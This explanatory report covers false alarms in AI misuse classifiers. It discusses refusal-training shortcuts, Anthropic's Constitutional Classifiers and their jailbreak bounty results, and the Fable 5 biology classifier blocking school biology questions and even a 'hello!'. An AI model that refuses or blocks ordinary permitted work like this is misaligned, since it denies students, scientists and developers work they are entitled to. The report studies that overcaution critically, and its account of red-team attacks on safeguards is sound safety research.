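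Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the idea by controlling the training data. They fine-tuned base models, which have had no safety training, on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones. They divided each answer to a harmful request into a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of why the request was harmful.

One experiment used five words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". Each appeared in about 51 of the harmful requests. The researchers trained one version of the model on explanations alone. For each of five other versions, they added the stock refusal to an answer only when the request contained the word chosen for that version. The requests were the same in every version, so any difference between versions should come from where the stock refusals appeared.

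They then gave every version 50 harmless requests for each word. The table shows the share of these requests that the model answered. The middle column averages the four versions in which the stock refusal was paired with one of the other words.

| Word in the harmless request | No stock refusals | Stock refusal paired with another word | Stock refusal paired with this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
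| kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

Each word had its lowest share of answered requests in the version that paired it with the stock refusal. The share for "money" also fell from 60% to 42% in all the other versions, so most of the drop for "money" did not come from pairing that word with a refusal. Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the pairing, which averages about 11 percentage points. For "kill" and "money", the difference is only about three requests out of 50 and could be chance.

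The experiment shows that a model can learn a keyword shortcut from a few dozen examples. The model still answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" requests, so the shortcut need not control most responses. The results group requests that use the word in another sense with harmless requests that use its usual sense, so they do not distinguish wrong-sense errors from topic errors.

In their main comparison, Kim and Kim trained models with a stock refusal added to either all the harmful requests or none. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts when trained with the stock refusal and 71% when trained with explanations alone. Explanations that named the specific request raised the share to 80%. Recall fell only slightly. On two sets of harmful prompts, the model trained with stock refusals complied with 2% of each, while the one trained on specific explanations complied with 4% and 5%.

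An analysis of Llama 3.1 8B supports the shortcut explanation. The researchers calculated which words in each prompt most influenced the model's answer, then inspected 79 XSTest cases by hand. In the model trained with stock refusals, a risky word had the most influence in 48 cases and an uninformative one in 24. In the model trained on explanations alone, words that mattered to the request had the most influence in 78 of the 79 cases.

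Opening every response to a harmful request the same way seems to encourage the model to rely on superficial cues, even when the opening isn't a refusal. With a single stock refusal, the model answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. Replacing that refusal with 15 different wordings raised the share to 55%. When the team instead began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44%.

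Developers commonly train classifiers on labels such as "allowed" and "harmful". These labels are as repetitive as a stock refusal and explain nothing, so a classifier might be at least as prone to the shortcut as a chatbot. Kim and Kim did not train any classifiers, so this is an inference.

The word that becomes a shortcut may not sound alarming. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines the wording that remains in a harmful training request after the openly harmful parts are removed. In a model's internal activations, the harmless requests it refused were closer to this leftover wording than those it answered. In a hazardous biology request, the leftover wording could be standard laboratory vocabulary. A classifier that learned to react to that vocabulary would make topic errors by flagging ordinary laboratory work, and wrong-sense errors by flagging the same words when they are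 used with everyday meanings.

### Reasoning before refusing

Another remedy is to have the model reason about a request before it refuses. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 models on 1,800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones, with a written reflection on the request before each refusal. Trained on reflections written by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B answered 96% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 64% after ordinary training. As after ordinary training, it complied with none of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 1% of the prompts in another harmful set.

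Gemma 2 9B complied with more harmful prompts after learning from its own reflections than after learning from GPT-4's. With its own reflections, its compliance rose from 4% to 7% on XSTest's unsafe prompts and from 7% to 10% on the other harmful set. With GPT-4's, compliance was 5% on XSTest's unsafe prompts and 3% on the other set.

Yuan and colleagues instead tested three methods of reducing the trigger word's influence on four Llama models without retraining them. Every method increased compliance with safe prompts, by 1.4 to 10.7 percentage points, but also with unsafe prompts, by 1.5 to 15.5 points. Deleting an ambiguous word from a keyword list similarly allows more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones.

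Reasoning about the whole request is therefore the more promising approach, at least for the second check in a cascade.

### Which words have the strongest effect

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of individual words across a whole vocabulary, mainly in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. They first identified a pattern in the model's activations, just before it begins an answer, that is stronger when a prompt contains alarming words and is associated with refusal. They then added each of 71,583 words to the end of several dozen harmless prompts and measured how much the pattern's strength changed on average.

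To check whether the measure predicts behaviour, the researchers added the ten words with the strongest effect to 20 other harmless prompts, which the model normally refused less than 1% of the time. These words raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did, with a 95% confidence interval of 28 to 47 points. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request.

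The words with the strongest effect were sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crimes, not biology terms. Even "bomb" ranked well below them, at the 97th percentile when the researchers used harmless prompts that the model already tended to refuse, and at the 70th with prompts it almost always answered. The two rankings correlated at only 0.32, so a word's effect depends considerably on the prompt around it.

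Zhang and colleagues could also predict a word's average effect from its context-free representation, the fixed vector the model starts with, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the measured effects. Because this vector blends all of a word's senses, the result might suggest that the model responds to words without using context to determine their meaning.

The result is weaker evidence than it seems that the model mistook one sense of a word for another. Averaging each word's effect over 40 prompts removes most of the influence of context before the prediction begins. The added words also played no part in the requests, so nothing in the prompt indicated which sense to choose. The experiment shows only that one word can cause a refusal.

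The ranking also gives little evidence about how a dedicated biology classifier would behave. A general-purpose model learns to refuse many kinds of request, and many of its training examples probably contain sexual and violent terms. In a classifier trained mainly on biological hazards, "culture" and "strain" could rank much higher.

### Biology words in both senses

No published test appears to give a biosecurity classifier the same word in both its biological and everyday senses. The benchmarks by Weidener and colleagues and by Wintermute and colleagues use biological tasks, so they can reveal topic errors and how dual-use requests are treated, but not confusion between a word's senses. The refusals of ordinary anatomy, physiology and pharmacology exam questions reported in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) are also topic errors.

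The biomedical test set NLM-WSD includes "culture" in both senses, but only in journal abstracts. Developers may have run their own tests without publishing them. The public evidence doesn't show how often a biosecurity classifier blocks a question about a strained muscle or a company's culture.

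## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published the rules behind one of its misuse classifiers, and a few of them deal with words with both a hazardous and an everyday meaning. The company calls its method Constitutional Classifiers. It described a first system in January 2025 and one that uses much less computing power in January 2026. For both, it reported refusals, computing power used and the results of paid attempts to bypass the system.

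### From written rules to a classifier

In this method, a constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts content into allowed and forbidden kinds. Anthropic gives the example of a constitution that permits recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, printed a full constitution for chemical weapons. Its harmful part covers acquiring, producing and weaponising certain controlled chemicals. Its harmless part is longer and has three groups:

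- Harmless chemistry, such as school experiments or the chemistry of baking.
- Harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as creating a fake ID.
- Harmless requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as writing a film review.

The fake ID counts as "harmless" here because the team wanted this classifier to detect chemical weapons and nothing else.

The constitution becomes a classifier in five steps:

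1. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and imitating the style of known attacks.
4. The team adds a pool of ordinary requests from contractors.
5. The team fine-tunes a language model to predict the labels.

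The first system had an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier gives a score after every token, which estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as one score exceeds the threshold. Whether an answer survives therefore depends on its highest score, so the team gradually shifted the training towards that quantity. If pₜ is the score after token t, the prediction they trained was

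p = (1 − ω) · pₜ + ω · max(p₁, …, pₜ)

where ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three-quarters of training. Using the maximum from the start could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would then influence each update.

This design limits how much context can help with an ambiguous word. Suppose an answer about a runner's calf scores too high at the word "strain". The system stops the answer there, before it reaches the advice about ice and rest that would have made the meaning obvious.

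### What harmless examples add

Some entries in the harmless list reuse vocabulary from the harmful one. The harmful list mentions concentrating chemicals and developing release systems for a weapon, while the harmless list includes "Increasing concentration when working" and developing release systems for a computer program. A classifier trained on both lists cannot separate them by the word "concentration" alone, just as harmless uses of "strain" removed the shortcut in the earlier toy example. Other entries, such as scaling up agricultural production, use a term in its usual sense but apply it to a harmless subject, so they are more likely to prevent topic errors.

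Sharma and colleagues tested the value of the harmless list by training classifiers without the examples generated from it, while keeping the contractors' requests. Including the examples improved robustness to attack by over 40%. Harmless examples help a classifier catch hazardous requests because they teach it to give harmless requests lower scores, so it can use a lower threshold without causing more false alarms.

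Removing any one of the three groups also made the classifiers worse. But fewer than ten of the roughly 50 entries in the last group reuse hazardous vocabulary, so the experiment cannot separately measure how much it helps to show a word in its everyday sense.

In preliminary experiments, the team also reduced false positives by finding subjects that a classifier blocked too often, adding them to the harmless list and retraining. Anthropic's August 2026 rewrite of its biology constitution had a similar aim.

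Adding harmless examples to the training data does not always improve a classifier. The team left out one set of supposedly benign examples, produced by automated attacks, because they were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the labels less reliable. Dual-use requests are likely to cause the same problem.

Classifiers also performed better when they were built on a model with no safety training than on one that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the safety training left unwanted associations, such as treating every discussion of explosives as harmful. This is consistent with Kim and Kim's finding that refusal training can teach a model to react to single words.

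### Results of the first system

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a subject. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

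Sharma and colleagues then expanded the harmless constitution, added training data and recalibrated the thresholds. An improved classifier for the same kinds of weapon had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, and fewer of the attack prompts used on the prototype succeeded against it. Raising the threshold alone would have let more attacks through, so the improvement must have come at least partly from better training. However, the comparison probably favours the improved classifier, because the attackers wrote those prompts against the prototype.

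The most widely quoted results come from another version, which used the chemical-weapons constitution. Its classifiers were built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model.

| | Claude alone | Claude with classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attack prompts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals in 5,000 real conversations | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
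| Computing cost | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

A rise of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is only 19 more conversations. Anthropic notes that the rise was not statistically significant, so the true effect could be close to zero or considerably larger than 0.38 points.

The team also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the task without training it as a classifier. The small trained classifiers blocked more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less, even when the larger model wrote out its reasoning first. Written reasoning evidently did not make up for the lack of training on the boundary between allowed and forbidden content. The team did not test a trained classifier that also reasons, which might do better than either.

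False alarms were much more common in chemistry. Sharma and colleagues collected 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. Claude itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the overall increase in refusals. The classifiers also blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test.

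Most of these were probably topic errors, since chemistry questions normally use chemical terms in their chemical sense. The team attributes the high rate on GPQA to the classifier's limited understanding of difficult chemistry. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness, which supports this explanation.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public test a version of the system focused on chemical weapons. The system made attacks much harder, but four participants still got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, and the company judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

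The first commercial deployment followed in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Their constitution had an intermediate class for uses that may be legitimate but are also relevant to weapons, and most dual-use requests would belong there. Vetted organisations could receive exemptions from some blocks.

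### Reading the request and answer together

For the next system, Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with the exchange classifier described in the first section. They compared it with their own version of the older design, with both thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In real traffic, the older design refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%.

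The exchange classifier also resisted attack better. The team counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in about 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation because it used a larger model to check the answers.

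The halving of refusals is consistent with the idea that answers help the classifier interpret ambiguous requests. If Claude replies to a question about a strain with advice on stretching, the question and answer together are easier to classify than the question alone. But the drop could also have other causes. The older design had two classifiers that could each raise a false alarm, and the team measured each system in its own first week of deployment, so the traffic differed.

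An answer can also clarify a word only if the request passes the classifier's first assessment, so the new design doesn't help if the classifier immediately flags a very short question containing "culture". The team didn't train the classifier specifically on pairs of requests and answers. They reused an input classifier, which had to interpret the answer using its general language ability.

### A cheaper first check

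To reduce the cost, the team put a smaller classifier in front. It examined every exchange and escalated about 10% of them to the exchange classifier. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run, so if the exchange classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first check accounts for 77% of that. Making the second check more efficient could therefore save little, so the team looked for a first check that used almost no compute.

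Linear probes were the obvious candidate because they reuse activations the main model has already computed. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had tested several on prompts about biological weapons. A probe that averaged over the whole request did poorly, since a short hazardous passage has little effect on the average of a long text. Another probe kept a running average, weighted towards recent tokens, and used its highest value. It performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

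That study also found that adding a weak first check can make a cascade slightly more accurate than its strong classifier alone, because the two make different mistakes. With a low enough threshold, the first check sends nearly everything hazardous to the second and clears some harmless requests that the second would have wrongly flagged. The researchers used a fixed set of test prompts, and they warn that the result may not hold against people who look for weaknesses in the first check.

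### How the new probe learns

The January 2026 probe gives each token a score called a logit, which is positive when harm is more likely than not and negative otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues changed the usual training in two ways.

The first was to average the logits over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one stray token cannot decide the result. In an invented example, a single token has a logit of 10 and the other fifteen have −2:

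average = (10 + 15 × (−2)) / 16 = −1.25

The stray token alone implies a probability of harm above 99.9%, but averaging lowers this to about 22%. Averaging may therefore prevent a false alarm when a probe scores one isolated word too high. It helps less when the error also affects the scores of surrounding words, or when the ambiguous word keeps recurring. In live use, the team replaced the 16-token average with a running average, which needs less memory.

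The second change determines which tokens matter most during training. If z̄ₜ is the averaged logit at token t, the weight of that token is

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / (sum of exp(z̄ / τ) over all tokens)

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1 and two tokens whose averaged logits are −3 and 2, the weights are about 0.7% and 99.3%.

The weights solve a problem caused by labelling whole exchanges. Two conversations may open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one may later become hazardous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening. With the weights, the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. But a confident flag anywhere in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty.

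The team tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. Results were worse when the classifier smoothed over far fewer or far more than 16 tokens, or used only some of the model's layers. With all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded.

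The team held the refusal rate on general conversation constant, so these tests compare recall and do not show whether smoothing or weighting reduced false alarms on biology. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they give no figure.

### Combining the scores

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines both logits:

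final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The second classifier therefore cannot always overrule the probe. Suppose the system blocks any request with a final score above 0 (an invented threshold), and the probe gives a request a score of 3. If the second classifier gives it −2, the final score is 0.75 and the system blocks it. The request would pass only if the second classifier scored it below about −3.7. A probe that scores scientific language too high can still cause a false alarm, even when the more capable classifier scores the request as harmless.

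Combining the probe with a classifier worked well against attacks because the two made different errors. Their scores on attack prompts were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the pair stopped more attacks than two classifiers combined. The researchers chose the best weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

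If the probe uses almost no compute, the escalation rate implies an average of about 0.055 units per exchange, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The table compares the four designs, with the older design's compute set at 100.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Queries refused in real traffic |
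|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system refused about 39% more queries than the cascade before it, but it used only a little over an eighth of the compute and appeared to resist attacks better. The probe's tendency to flag harmless science may explain some of the increase in refusals.

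In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system and no universal jailbreak. The trend across the four systems is encouraging, but one vulnerability is too few to establish a rate. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the oldest one, and discoveries were independent, attackers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed the rewards and some of the questions between rounds. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

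### Comparing 0.38% with 0.05%

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things.

| | 0.38% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Increase in refusals over Claude alone | Share of traffic that the classifiers flagged |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Sample | 5,000 conversations | One month of traffic, December 2025 |
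| Protected model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The first difference makes the new system look slightly worse than it is. Claude would have refused some of the flagged queries anyway, so the classifiers increased total refusals by less than 0.05 percentage points. Counting by query instead of by conversation could have a much larger effect, making the new system look better than it is. If a conversation contains ten queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag is about 0.5%, which is higher than 0.38%. Flags probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower the 0.5%. The scope also differs, since the 0.38% came from classifiers that screened only for chemical weapons.

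A better comparison is between 0.050% and the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design, because both are shares of queries in real traffic. That is a drop of about 32%. The comparison is still imperfect, since the systems ran at different times and protected different models, but it suggests that most of the 87% drop came from changes in measurement, thresholds or training data rather than from the probe and the cascade.

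An earlier claim of a tenfold drop may have the same weakness. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* announced that false positives had fallen tenfold since the company first described the classifiers and twofold since Claude Opus 4. The exchange classifier's 0.038% is exactly a tenth of 0.38% and about half of 0.073%. If the announcement used these figures, only the twofold drop is a fair comparison.

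These rates may not hold for later models, because Anthropic deliberately blocked a wider margin of benign requests for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

### Ambiguous words

The rates do not distinguish wrong-sense errors from topic errors, so the refused queries could include many questions about muscle strains or none. Neither paper sorts its false alarms by cause or tests the same word in two senses. Anthropic could identify the causes by having people label a sample of blocked queries.

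The design is some indirect evidence that wrong-sense errors are uncommon. The classifiers are language models, which usually identify the right sense of a word when they have enough context. The chemical-weapons constitution includes everyday uses of at least two hazardous-sounding words, and the final system smooths out isolated high scores. The low XSTest block rate that Jordan found for Claude Opus 5's classifier is also consistent with these errors being uncommon.

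Anthropic introduced exchange classifiers to detect hazardous content behind innocent wording, which could make wrong-sense errors more likely. Avoiding those errors requires recognising when hazardous-sounding words are used innocently. Both tasks require context, but a classifier trained to detect hidden meanings may also find them where there are none. The exchange classifier's lower refusal rate suggests that this did not happen on a large scale in general traffic, but it is weak evidence about requests from biologists.

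## Claude Fable 5's biology classifier, June to August 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 had extra classifiers for several subjects, including biology and chemistry. When a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest requests.

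### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Earlier Claude models had classifiers for a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic doubted that this was still enough, because well-funded groups might use its models for dangerous research and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, its new models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. They outperformed specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for this task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

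Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models concludes that they could help with known biological or chemical weapons but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel ones. Anthropic found the second judgement much less clear than it had been for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad classifier so that people who work on subjects other than biology could use it at once. It estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months. The switch to Opus 4.8 made the broad classifier easier to justify, because a blocked user still got an answer. By the threshold formula given earlier, the threshold can be lower when false alarms do less harm. Developers who used Fable 5 through the API benefited less, since they received a refusal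 unless they had set up the switch themselves.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions. If a session has ten queries, each with the same independent chance of a flag, 5% of sessions is about 0.5% of queries. That is ten times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their final system. However, the 5% is an upper limit and also covers other subjects, such as cybersecurity. It is also an average over all sessions, which makes it a poor guide to how often biologists were flagged.

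### "Cancer", "protein" and "hello"

Complaints began within a day. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) shows Claude switching to the weaker model after basic questions about cancer. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Silicon Canals reports that other users lost access to Fable 5 when they asked what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes disease). According to *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026), users also lost access while doing calculations about photosynthesis.

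Unutmaz's wording suggests that the classifier reacted to the word "cancer", but a classifier that blocks almost all biology would probably block a question about cancer however the user phrased it. Telling the two explanations apart would require asking about tumours without using the word, and also asking about Cancer the star sign. A block would be a wrong-sense error only if the question was about the star sign.

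Results also changed from day to day. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" on June 10 triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in between, or other text in the conversation may have differed.

Mike Famulare, who works on disease modelling at the Gates Foundation, reported that the classifier fired on the first turn of nearly every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In one of these sessions he had typed only "hello!". The greeting has no biological meaning, so its wording cannot explain the block.

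Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to text he had not typed. Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026) explains that Claude Code sends standing text with every request, including its own instructions and the names of any tools the user has connected. One of Famulare's tools had "Global_Burden_of_Disease" in its name.

That explanation is plausible. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* confirms that the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and content from connected services. The independent test described below also ran through Claude Code, and 77 of its 120 questions passed, so the program's standard instructions were probably not enough to trigger the classifier, and something particular to Famulare's set-up must have contributed. Disconnecting the tools and typing "hello!" again would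 test this easily. If Famulare is right, this was a topic error, because "disease" in the tool's name did mean disease.

In a second case, a developer typed "hi", and a classifier fired only after Fable 5 had replied with a greeting. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* reports that several users reproduced this. Hidden text is again the most likely cause, but it is unclear which text was responsible or whether the biology classifier was the one that fired.

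Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew the safeguards would block some benign requests at first. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

These early complaints come from only a few days of use. Just before the first weekend, the US government barred foreign users from both models. According to Techzine, Anthropic could not verify users' identities quickly enough, so it withdrew the models altogether. Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that the company was preparing to restore global access after the government lifted the restrictions.

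### The 120-question test

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small independent test that measured how often the classifier blocked harmless questions, which individual complaints cannot show. The testers used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, the broad academic test mentioned earlier. Three subjects had no plausible connection to the safeguards, three were ordinary coursework close to a restricted field, and two (virology and computer security) were fields the testers expected the classifiers to target.

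The testers ran each multiple-choice question in a separate session of Claude Code 2.1.161, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. A script recorded whether the system answered or returned an error citing Anthropic's usage policy. The testers ran the same questions through Opus 4.8 for comparison.

| Subject | Blocked with Fable 5 | Blocked with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
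| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All subjects | 43 of 120 (36%) | 0 of 120 |

The classifier blocked 43 of the 60 questions about biology, chemistry and medicine (72%) and none of the other 60. The overall rate of 36% is a poor guide to everyday use because it depends on the mix of subjects.

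Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample. At 95% confidence, 15 blocks out of 15 imply a true rate above about 82% for similar school biology questions, and no blocks in 45 imply a rate below about 6.4% for mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. There is only weak evidence that school biology was blocked more often than virology, a difference the testers emphasise. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten.

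The testers warn that Anthropic can change the classifier at any time, so their figures describe a single moment. Using Claude Code could also have affected the results, because it adds its own text to each request and sometimes switches to Opus 4.8 instead of returning an error. If the script missed such a switch, it counted a blocked question as answered, and 43 is too low. The figure could also be too high, because a classifier that reads the answer has almost nothing to judge in a one-letter reply. A full explanation of natural selection might have been easier to recognise as harmless.

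*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, collects several larger evaluations in which the blocks were also concentrated in science. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked ones. When Vals AI counted each block as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%. Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered nearly 38% of the questions after a block, so the classifiers blocked at least that share.

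Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its cybersecurity questions, whereas the 120-question test had none in computer security. The testers suggest the results may differ because the cybersecurity classifier responds to code and practical operations but not to textbook knowledge.

### Why these were mostly topic errors

According to Anthropic's system card, the new classifiers trigger when they detect topics related to biology and chemistry, among other subjects. A classifier like this can interpret every word correctly and still block a school biology question, because it is meant to recognise biology.

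The published examples of blocked questions fit this account, because they all use scientific terms in their scientific senses. They include questions about natural selection in giraffes, which change to a strand of mRNA would do the most damage, the electron transport chain (a stage of respiration), the sense of taste, and how a muscle's energy store recovers after hard exercise. The testers printed only seven of the 43 blocked questions, and none came from virology, but virology questions normally use scientific terms in their scientific senses too.

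The comparison with Opus 4.8 is stronger evidence. Anthropic runs its older, narrower weapons classifiers on all its recent leading models, and on Opus 4.8 they blocked none of the same 120 questions. Fable 5's biology classifier blocks a much wider range of content, which is enough to explain the difference, though the classifiers may also have differed in other ways.

The classifier blocked none of the 30 questions about philosophy and econometrics. A classifier that often confused word senses would have blocked some of them, because philosophers write about agents and cultures, and econometricians write about populations. However, the testers did not choose the questions for their ambiguous words, so the 30 questions may have contained hardly any.

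The test cannot rule out that wrong-sense errors were numerous across the service, because most traffic has nothing to do with biology. If 1% of queries concern biology and the classifier blocks 72% of them, those blocks make up 0.72% of all queries. A wrong-sense error rate of about 0.73% among the other 99% would produce just as many false alarms, and a test with no blocks in 60 questions could easily miss a rate that low. The case for topic errors therefore also depends on the system's design and on the complaints, which are mostly about biological subjects. A low threshold may well have caused some wrong-sense errors too, particularly in short questions.

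### The August update

Anthropic switched to a new biology classifier on August 6 in its own apps and developer platform. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also offer the model, were to switch later, so for a time the same question could get different results depending on the platform.

Anthropic describes the work in four steps:

1. Staff rewrote the constitution, the set of written rules from which the classifier learns, and described harmless uses in detail.
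2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. The team produced new training data from the revised rules.
4. The team retrained the classifier and checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. The remaining switches now go to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. The classifier still blocks much of what Anthropic regards as dual-use work, including virology, toxicology, and drug and molecular design. It also still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless as a safety margin, though that margin is now smaller.

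Like the remedy Sharma and colleagues had used on their first system, this one addressed topic errors. The new examples of harmless biology could also have taught the classifier to interpret ambiguous words better, but Anthropic did not report whether they did.

If the new classifier still blocks every hazardous or dual-use request that the launch version blocked, the 85% figure means that such requests made up at most 15% of the launch version's switches in Anthropic's test. At least 85% would have been for requests that the company now considers acceptable.

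But a loss of recall could also produce this figure. The table shows two hypothetical outcomes for 1,000 requests that the old classifier blocked.

| Requests blocked | Old classifier | New classifier, same recall | New classifier, lower recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Dual-use | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Harmless | 900 | 50 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

Both new classifiers reduce the total by 85%, but the second misses half of the hazardous requests that the old one caught. Anthropic's check in the fourth step makes a loss that large unlikely. However, the word "generally" allows for some misses, and Anthropic did not publish recall for either version.

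Anthropic did not publish the false-positive rates or the revised constitution. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from a decision to allow more. Anthropic credits both. Its diagram shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous end of the scale, and the company says the classifier also became better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones. The 120 questions and the scripts that ran them are public, so anyone with access to the new classifier could repeat that test. This would measure the change in false alarms on textbook questions, but not the change in recall.

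According to Anthropic's help page, biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. The company cites this to explain why it charges for requests that the biology classifier blocks before any output, a policy meant to discourage organised attacks on the safeguards. It does not charge for such early blocks in cybersecurity. The page gives no figures, and Anthropic does not count blocked dual-use requests as false positives.

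### Verified access for life scientists

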